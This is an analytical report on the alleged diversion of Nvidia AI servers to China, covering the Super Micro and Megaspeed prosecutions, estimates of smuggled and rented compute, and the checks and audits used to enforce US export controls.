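Company-1's purchases averaged roughly $100 million a month over the two years, so those weeks were unusually busy. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to require licences for most such buyers from 15 May 2025. This may explain the rush, although prosecutors have not suggested it.

### How the alleged scheme got past Super Micro's checks

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as Company-1's orders grew, and they put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang then worked to remove the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its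 purchases.

If this is true, the staff noticed the right warning sign, that the buyer had ordered more servers than its buildings could hold, but colleagues with sales to make got around them. An electricity supply would have been harder to fake than a lease. $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers at $400,000 each. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so running all of them would take more than 60 megawatts, not counting cooling. An auditor could have asked the local power company whether Company-1 had a supply close to that size.

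Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replicas for Super Micro's compliance team to inspect, including during an audit in August 2025, when the real servers had already gone to China. The inspections took place at warehouses, where nobody expects servers to be running, so a replica only had to look right and carry a plausible serial number.

Prosecutors allege that some of the same replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. They published surveillance images that they say show Sun and another broker preparing the replicas. In their March announcement, they called this "an attempt to pass" the inspection and did not say whether it succeeded. The inspection came about seven months after the spring shipments, too late to stop them even if the inspector recognized the replicas as fakes.

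### What Sun admitted and what Liaw denies

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). He admitted four counts, and China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that one of them was conspiracy to obstruct justice, which prosecutors had not charged in March. It also dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, while the March announcement covered purchases from 2024. BIS published its tighter chip rules in October 2023.

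Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reported that Liaw entered his plea on 1 April. The court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026). Prosecutors will have to persuade a jury that Liaw took part, regardless of what Sun has admitted about himself. Chang remains a fugitive.

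Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. The company pointed this out on the day of the indictment in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later argued that the men had deceived the company too. The prosecutors' account partly supports Liang, because it describes the compliance team as a target of the deception. But Liaw was a director and a senior executive, and US law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit for its benefit.

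In December Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals", but its own investigation seems to have found wider problems. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had disciplined staff in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some of them, for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. Their breaches may have been much less serious than the alleged conspiracy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, has also demanded documents about Super Micro's customers. Fortune noted in March that Super Micro had broken export-control rules before the Liaw case.

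### The alleged orders for Megaspeed

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier indictment in the same case. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a new defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Prosecutors also alleged for the first time that some of the diverted servers were for Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS had visited in June 2025.

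Shao allegedly paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who had ordered them. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Prosecutors say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military (Scribner, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, 2026). If they can prove this, the case would support BIS's stated reason for the controls much more directly than a sale to a Chinese internet company would.

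Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that in November the company called its business "legitimate and lawful".

Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025. The most detailed account of what allegedly followed is Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Its newsroom used AI tools to compile the article from official and press reports, so the details need some caution. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's compliance process. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list, Liaw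 allegedly urged Shao to order another 256 servers.

Japan is a close American ally and is not among the five countries that BIS added in November 2026, so a country-based licence requirement would probably not have stopped an order from a Japanese company. The remaining safeguard would have been for the seller to ask why this company wanted so many servers, but prosecutors say a senior executive of the seller already knew the reason.

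Suspicion of Megaspeed also spread slowly. US authorities began investigating the company in 2024. Super Micro blocked it in February 2025 and Nvidia in June, but the government did not put it on a public trade blacklist until November 2026, 21 months after Super Micro had acted. During that time, another server maker could have checked the public lists without finding Megaspeed. Investigators have good reason to keep quiet while they collect evidence, and an earlier listing might only have led the buyers to use a new front company sooner. But officials could have warned the few large server makers in confidence.

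Neither Shao nor Chang is in American custody. A possible 30-year sentence may do little to deter someone who can stay abroad indefinitely. Liaw, an American citizen living in California, has far more to lose, as do executives like him at other companies.

### Other prosecutions

The other main cases since 2025 are smaller, and most of officials' claims about them are allegations. The table lists the stage each case had reached on the date shown.

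| Case | Value | Route | Stage | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $390 million | US server makers to Singapore, then Malaysia; final destination unknown | Three men charged with fraud, February 2025 | Buyers' assurances about the end user |
| California | Tens of millions of dollars | Freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, then China | Two people charged, August 2025 | Export papers naming freight companies |
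| Texas | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | One man and his company pleaded guilty, October 2025; two more men charged by December | Buyers' statements and shipping papers |
| Florida | $3.9 million in payments from China | Malaysia and Thailand, then China | Four people charged, November 2025 | Check on a supposed property company |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | An order of more than $100 million | Thailand, then China (planned) | Three men charged, March 2026 | Identity of the Thai buyers |

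The Texas case is the best established of these because it produced guilty pleas. The man admitted smuggling and illegal exports, and prosecutors said he and others had shipped, or tried to ship, Nvidia H100s and H200s under false descriptions. In a related complaint of 28 November, the US Department of Justice (2025) also charged Benlin Yuan with conspiring to violate export controls.

The US Department of Justice alleges that, starting in May 2023, the three men in the Zheng case used the names of Thai companies to order servers from a Californian manufacturer. In MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026), officials say only that the chips were worth "millions of dollars". *‘Do Not Mention China’* (Lucas, 2026) reports that one order was for more than $100 million. An order may never be filled, so that figure is the most the order could have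 delivered, not the amount smuggled.

In most of these schemes, the chips allegedly travelled openly as ordinary freight, with false information about who was buying them or what the boxes held. In California, prosecutors said the defendants had sent more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, which has long been a red flag. In Florida, a company whose name suggested that it dealt in property allegedly bought data-centre chips. Basic questions would have raised doubts in either case.

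Singapore does not enforce American export controls, so its prosecutors charged the three men with fraud, for allegedly lying to the suppliers about where the servers would end up. The prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that anyone broke American law, or even that the servers reached China. A written end-user statement may not stop a dishonest buyer, but it gives a local prosecutor a specific lie to charge. Other importing countries could probably bring similar charges under ordinary fraud law, without a new agreement with the United States.

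### Why the cases do not add up to a total

Prosecutors can only charge schemes that somebody has discovered, so court files don't show how much smuggling goes undetected. Ten prosecuted schemes could be half of the total or one in a hundred. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or just more investigators. Estimating the total requires other evidence, such as sales records and surveys of the Chinese market.

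The cases are also unrepresentative. In *Liaw*, Company-1's payments allegedly passed through banks in New York, one defendant lived in California, and the participants discussed their plans in messages that investigators later read. A scheme among foreign companies that pay in Chinese currency and write little down would be much harder to prosecute in the United States. Prosecuted cases therefore probably involve American insiders, American warehouses and careless smugglers more often than diversion as a whole does.

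The dollar values in these cases cannot be meaningfully added together because they measure different things. Company-1's $2.5 billion is a total for purchases, the Texas figure includes attempted exports, and the Florida figure counts payments. The alleged orders for Megaspeed may also overlap with Company-1's purchases, so a combined total could count some orders twice.

Nor do the cases cover computing power that Chinese companies obtained lawfully, such as chips they rented in Malaysia before November 2026.

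### What Nvidia said and when

In May 2025 Jensen Huang dismissed reports that Nvidia's most advanced chips were reaching China. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) quotes him: "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." His reasons were that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighed nearly two tonnes and that buyers monitored themselves carefully.

According to the prosecutors in *Liaw*, about half a billion dollars' worth of servers had gone to China in the few weeks before the press reported Huang's remarks. He may not have known about these shipments, but his argument about weight was weak even then. The indictment covers servers built with H100, H200 and B200 chips, and an eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms. Freight companies also move two-tonne loads every day.

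Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, saying that, "regretfully", he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He described a vast supply chain with leaks along the way. He attributed the problem to Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026).

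That description fits the allegations about Company-1 fairly well. Nvidia supplies chips to Super Micro, which sold servers to Company-1, which allegedly passed them to brokers with buyers in China. Nvidia's own sales records would probably have ended at Super Micro. The description does not fit Megaspeed, which Nvidia knew well enough to put on a no-sell list. Huang told senators that Nvidia did this because Megaspeed would not open some boxes, and that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. Nvidia therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed on suspicion alone, as BIS's guidance on unresolved red flags would require. It did so about a month after Huang had publicly denied that there was any evidence of diversion.

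In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang accepted that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully" with whatever policy the government sets. He also said he believed that Nvidia had not sent restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. Under the EAR's knowledge standard, however, a seller can break the law without believing that its customer is diverting chips or will do so, so Huang's statement, even if true, does not settle whether Nvidia complied. Nvidia is now conducting its own review of possible export-control violations and has told the SEC that its quarterly report will be late.

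Officials have linked Jensen Huang's private life to compliance because he had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Jensen Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy, and the attorney general has said the Justice Department has no evidence that he broke the law. Even if he never intervened, Nvidia employees who knew of the relationship might have hesitated to question a customer so close to their chief executive.

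### Billed in Singapore, shipped elsewhere

Nvidia's sales figures used to be a poor guide to where its chips were. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, the company billed $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore. Caro reports that shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue, or at most about $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of the goods billed there were shipped elsewhere.

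Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is common and lawful. Most of the goods may well have gone to ordinary data centres in other countries, so the gap between sales billed to Singapore and goods shipped there is not an estimate of smuggling. But an official looking for diverted chips could learn almost nothing from the billing address.

Nvidia now reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. These figures are more relevant to rules that depend on a company's ownership, but they reveal even less about where the chips are. Nvidia acknowledges in its latest annual report that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters location.

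Caro argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips went. That seems to describe its incentives correctly, since Nvidia earns the same from a chip that ends up in Shenzhen as from one that stays in Johor. The danger to the company comes later, if Congress or BIS decides it can no longer rely on Nvidia's word. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, raised that possibility when Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified, asking whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having repeatedly lied to justify chip sales to China.

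### Nvidia's new compliance posts

Huang told the committee that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to him. Nvidia has also deployed tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. Huang said that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government.

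Sharing information could help a great deal, especially if Nvidia told BIS and the server makers whenever it stopped selling to a customer. In his written statement, Huang did not commit to that or say whether the new compliance officer could block a sale that he or the sales staff wanted. Super Micro already had a compliance team that could put shipments on hold, but if the prosecutors are right, executives responsible for sales could get the holds removed. Nvidia would be better protected against the same failure if a board committee, not the chief executive, had to approve the release of any shipment that compliance staff had stopped.

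## How many chips get through

Most estimates of chip smuggling build on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

The range is so wide because nobody knew how many smugglers there were or how much each one sold. The model covers two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, order directly from server makers and send part of each order to China. Each unknown has a range of plausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation draws from those ranges many times, and the reported range is the spread of the resulting totals.

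They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable, with good reason, since dealers can advertise chips they only hope to obtain, and two dealers can list the same chips.

### A common unit

Raw chip counts are hard to compare because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. Researchers convert the counts to H100-equivalents (H100e) by weighting each chip by its speed on 8-bit numbers relative to Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.5, an A100 as 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15.

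CNAS assumed that about two-thirds of the smuggled chips were of the H100 class and the rest were A100s. Its unrounded median of 136,000 chips therefore converts as follows:

136,000 × (0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.32) ≈ 105,000 H100e

Like TPP, H100e ignores memory. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e, although an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model. H100e is therefore a better guide to how much training a country can do than to how much it can run finished models.

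### Extrapolating from known cases

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

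The calculation for chips leaving supply chains starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so nearly 90% of the total comes from two cases that no court has yet decided. Epoch AI then lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

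The detection rate affects the result most. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged total reached China, and investigators and journalists find 80% of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. At a 25% detection rate it is 600,000, and at 10% it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's median is 25%, partly because about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud come to light. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, which may be higher or lower than either.

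Estimates of the number of chips also depend on the assumed server price. Epoch AI converted the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case to about 80,000 chips, which implies roughly $250,000 per eight-chip server. At $400,000 per server, the same money would buy 50,000 chips.

Epoch AI based one estimate on chips on sale in China, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. For example, 75 dealers selling 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000. Epoch AI then raised the result by about a fifth because some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. The median estimate was 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, compared with 530,000 for the estimate based on allegations.

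*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in spring 2026, reached a similar estimate of 452,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same CNAS study. All three also depend on many of the same news reports. The Super Micro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

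According to Epoch AI's annual figures, smuggled computing power tripled from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by only two-thirds. Much of the growth came from smugglers switching to more powerful chips such as the B200, so a customs service could intercept the same share of shipments as before and still let far more computing power through.

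### The 1.5-gigawatt figure

The largest recent estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, excluding the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. The figure comes from a model the firm sells to subscribers, which tracks where every AI chip is made and where it goes. The article gives no error range or starting date, so outsiders cannot check the figure as they can check Epoch AI's.

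Converting gigawatts to a chip count requires assuming which chips are used and whether the power figure includes cooling and the rest of the server.

| Assumption | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s, with servers and cooling | 1.6 kW | 940,000 | 940,000 |
| All H100s, with servers | 1.25 kW | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| All B200s, with servers | 1.8 kW | 830,000 | 2.1 million |
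| All B200s, chips alone | 1 kW | 1.5 million | 3.75 million |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* used the equivalent of one kilowatt per chip to get its headline figure of "up to 1.5 million" GPUs, which leaves no power for the rest of the server. The real mix probably includes both H100s and B200s, so a total between 1.2 and 2.1 million H100 equivalents is more likely.

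That is two or three times Epoch AI's median, but Epoch AI's count ends in December 2025. If smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, its figure would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by mid-November 2026, close to the lower end of the SemiAnalysis range, so the two estimates may differ much less than their headline figures suggest.

Satellite images are unlikely to show how many chips have been smuggled. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has at most 286 megawatts of capacity for AI equipment, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The smuggled chips would fill more than five campuses of that size, but they are probably spread over many smaller sites, and satellite images don't show whose chips are inside a building.

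### Gaps in the trade records

SemiAnalysis later published some supporting evidence from customs statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. The main reason is that China lists the country where goods were made, while Taiwan lists the country it ships them to. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan.

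This gap shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but most ordinary servers can lawfully take that route. The price is stronger evidence, because only AI servers cost as much as the average that Nanos and colleagues found in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures, which was $350,000 to $450,000 per server even with ordinary machines included. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight B200s, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e.

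Juniewicz made a narrower comparison, covering only trade between Malaysia and China, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e if the prices and chip types were those Epoch AI used for the Super Micro case. That would be more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all routes.

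It makes sense that the Chinese figure is higher, since selling these chips is legal in China and an importer there has less reason to lie to customs than an exporter in Malaysia. But Nanos and colleagues go too far in calling the public data "infallible". Traders fill in the forms, and dealers have admitted labelling shipments as tea or toys, which would keep them out of the server statistics. SemiAnalysis also believes the largest flow is re-exports from the United States, which a comparison of Malaysian and Chinese records would miss.

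### Counts from documents and interviews

Counts of documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the gap in the Malaysian trade figures. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These records are good evidence about particular buyers, several of them with defence ties, but they are almost no help in estimating the total because few traders name the chip on a public form.

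Reporters who talk to dealers find much more. In 2025 the Financial Times counted about $1 billion of smuggled chips in a single quarter. It relied on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Dealers may exaggerate to attract customers, which would make such a count too high, but reporters also probably miss companies that smuggle only for themselves.

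The biggest allegation appeared after Epoch AI's report. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes reporting by The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. If the mix of chips was the same as in the Super Micro case, that would be about 420,000 H100e, more than all the allegations on Epoch AI's list combined. The claim comes from two people who know her, and some of the chips may be the ones that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting.

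### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia has disputed the evidence about Megaspeed. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI's figure of 111,000 H100e comes from the missing 50,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, and Jensen Huang has said the company "counted every one".

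Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, replies that Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia could answer both points by publishing the count for each site, or by giving BIS the serial numbers.

If Nvidia is right, the total alleged on Epoch AI's list would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. The final estimate would fall by a smaller proportion, because Epoch AI had already allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing. The trade gaps and the Super Micro case would remain. Jensen Huang now accepts that smuggling happens, so the dispute is mostly about its scale.

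### Chips rented abroad

Renting was generally legal until November 2026, so Chinese companies had little reason to hide it from their suppliers. The amount rented is still harder to estimate than the amount smuggled, because cloud companies do not publish how much computing power their Chinese customers use. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026.

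ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting a median of about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up ranges for known projects in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, then applied a multiplier for unreported projects. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance. In one well-documented deal, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or 37,500 H100e (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). ChinaTalk's median is equivalent to about 27 deals of that size.

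King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower limit is the amount that news reports attribute to Chinese customers. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e that chip companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computing power leaves 16 million, and subtracting what American AI laboratories have reserved leaves 11 million. After examining the smaller buyers more closely, King reduced this to about 9 million that anyone could rent. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower limit, because Chinese companies would have to rent every available chip to reach the upper one.

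The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the rented total at about 1 million H100e in October 2026 and expected 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That forecast predates the November 2026 rule. SemiAnalysis has since counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Rented capacity will probably grow much more slowly than forecast unless BIS approves many licences.

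### Smuggled chips beside China's other sources

ChinaTalk's supply count is the most convenient for comparison because it covers every source in the same unit. It runs to roughly the end of 2025.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
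| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

On these figures, smugglers brought in about as much computing power as China bought legally. Using Epoch AI's 660,000 instead would raise the smuggled share to 22%. Epoch AI itself says smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, but it leaves out rented chips, which explains most of the difference. Legal sales since then have changed these shares little. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under licence by November 2026.

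Smuggled chips are also more useful for training than their share suggests. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has roughly half the performance of an H100, according to Epoch AI, while a smuggled B200 has two and a half times the performance of an H100. But Nvidia will not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk was unsure how well large clusters of them would work. Financing filings suggest that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the filings, but if they are right, at least one leading laboratory finds such servers usable.

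Rented chips seem to be useful for large training runs, although ChinaTalk also doubted this because of the delay in sending data between China and data centres abroad. Training needs fast connections between the chips in a cluster, but the engineers directing it can be thousands of kilometres away. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

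In the second part of its study, ChinaTalk tried to check the total by estimating how much computing power Chinese AI services need. It again arrived at 2.8 million H100e, but this is weak confirmation because the method seems to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk calculated that the services and training runs required at least 558,000 H100e of installed chips, which already included chips that sit idle part of the time. It then divided that figure by 20%, its guess at the share of all Chinese AI chips working at any moment. Dividing only the computing power in use, about 271,000 H100e on average, by the same 20% would give roughly 1.4 million.

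Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI computing power, comparable to what the American company xAI had at the end of 2025. But Grunewald estimates that smuggling and renting together account for almost half of China's AI computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that if the United States strictly enforced its controls on both and also stopped licensing H200s, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese companies can use, instead of 6 times.

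## Customer checks, inspections and audits in practice

Stricter enforcement would mean checking, for each buyer and site, whether chips are at their documented locations and who is using them. Most of the tools for this come from ordinary trade and accounting. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews ten tools that BIS, exporters or private auditors could start using within about a year.

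The two researchers rated each tool by how reliably it would catch three kinds of adversary: well-funded organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to sell to forbidden destinations. A "high" rating means all three would find the tool difficult to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated adversary could evade it, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could defeat it alone. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and are not based on tests. The table leaves out their tenth tool, which estimates a chip's location from signal delays.

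| Tool | Who would carry it out | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation checks | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | Forged papers |
| Enhanced KYC checks | Exporter or auditor | Medium | Hidden owners |
| Line-of-business checks | Auditor | Low | Plausible front companies |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | High | Replicas with false serial numbers |
| Fixed-camera video inspection | BIS or auditor | Medium | Synthetic video |
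| Guided video walkthrough | BIS or auditor, with site staff holding the camera | Medium | Staged equipment |
| Random return requests | BIS or auditor, with US posts abroad receiving the chips | High | Copied serial numbers |
| Audits of sellers' KYC | Auditor, with BIS reviewing | Medium | Sellers that leave customers out |
| Audits of cloud capacity | Cloud company, with BIS or an auditor reviewing | Medium | Customers that split work between providers |

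The auditors in the table would be private firms accredited by BIS, and no such accreditation exists yet.

### Documents and customers

A documentation check examines the papers that should exist for each sale in a random sample of exported chips. The checker first compares the licence, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement to see whether the parties, quantities and destination agree. The checker then compares these documents with evidence that the goods moved, such as the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log.

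Chips become harder to trace as they change hands. Some buyers deal directly with Nvidia or a server maker, but others buy from small resellers around the world, whose records BIS cannot easily obtain. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that documentation checks can realistically only confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. The alleged scheme in *United States v. Liaw* would probably have passed such a check, because the servers went to the company named in the documents before they went on to China.

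KYC checks concentrate on the buyer. Huang told senators that Nvidia has a team that checks proposed sales for red flags. Exporters typically collect a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements, and some compare these with a local business register. For high-risk customers, Avellar and Grunewald would also require the full chain of owners with their percentage stakes, the names of directors, the address of the data centre and a declaration that the chips are not for military use. The exporter would then screen the customer against the US government's blacklists.

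List screening is quick, but it finds only companies that officials have already listed, so Megaspeed would have passed until November 2026. Tracing ownership can reveal a listed company behind an unlisted one. Commercial platforms do this automatically using corporate filings, so they can miss an owner who hides behind a nominee.

End-use statements have a similar weakness. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) points out that customers supply the information about themselves, and that a company planning to divert goods will not admit it. The article recommends checking the statements against outside data.

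A line-of-business check compares the declared use of the chips with the customer's known business. A large order from a small biology laboratory would stand out. But a cloud company can justify almost any number of chips, and running a real cloud company is one of the two smuggling routes in the CNAS model.

### The vacant office in Beijing

Early evidence on how well BIS screens Chinese recipients of H200s is not encouraging. In 2026 the Commerce Department cleared a Chinese company called New Matrix to assemble H200s into AI servers. New York Times reporters later visited its listed address in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing and found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, and the local property managers had no record of it, according to the New York Times report, republished in The Business Times as *Empty offices,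 ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

New Matrix was 17 months old when the report appeared. Chinese corporate records connect its owners to a private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024. 彭 (2026) identifies the fund as Wise Road in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix may be a front for companies associated with the fund. This is their inference, and the US government has not confirmed it.

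An empty registered office does not prove diversion, because companies often register at one address and work at another. New Matrix could be assembling servers in a factory elsewhere. But the reporters relied on corporate records, other Chinese-language information and a visit, and BIS or the exporter could have done the same before the approval. Tracing New Matrix's owners would have led them to the fund, even though screening its name against the blacklists would presumably have turned up nothing.

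The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send someone to examine a buyer before it decides on a licence. It carried out only 54 of these pre-licence checks worldwide in fiscal 2025, for goods of every kind, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In calendar 2025 it processed about 30,500 licence applications, or roughly 565 for each check.

Haste may also have played a part. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. But the Commerce Department's inspector general had earlier judged the licensing process adequate for limiting the risk that approved exports would help China's military, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. A process that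 is adequate for most goods can still fail when senior officials want one product approved quickly.

Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

### How many chips an inspector has to check

Before an on-site inspection, the inspector obtains the licence, the delivery records, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. At the site, the inspector compares the list with the equipment. Reading every serial number could take weeks at a large data centre, so the inspector would check a random sample.

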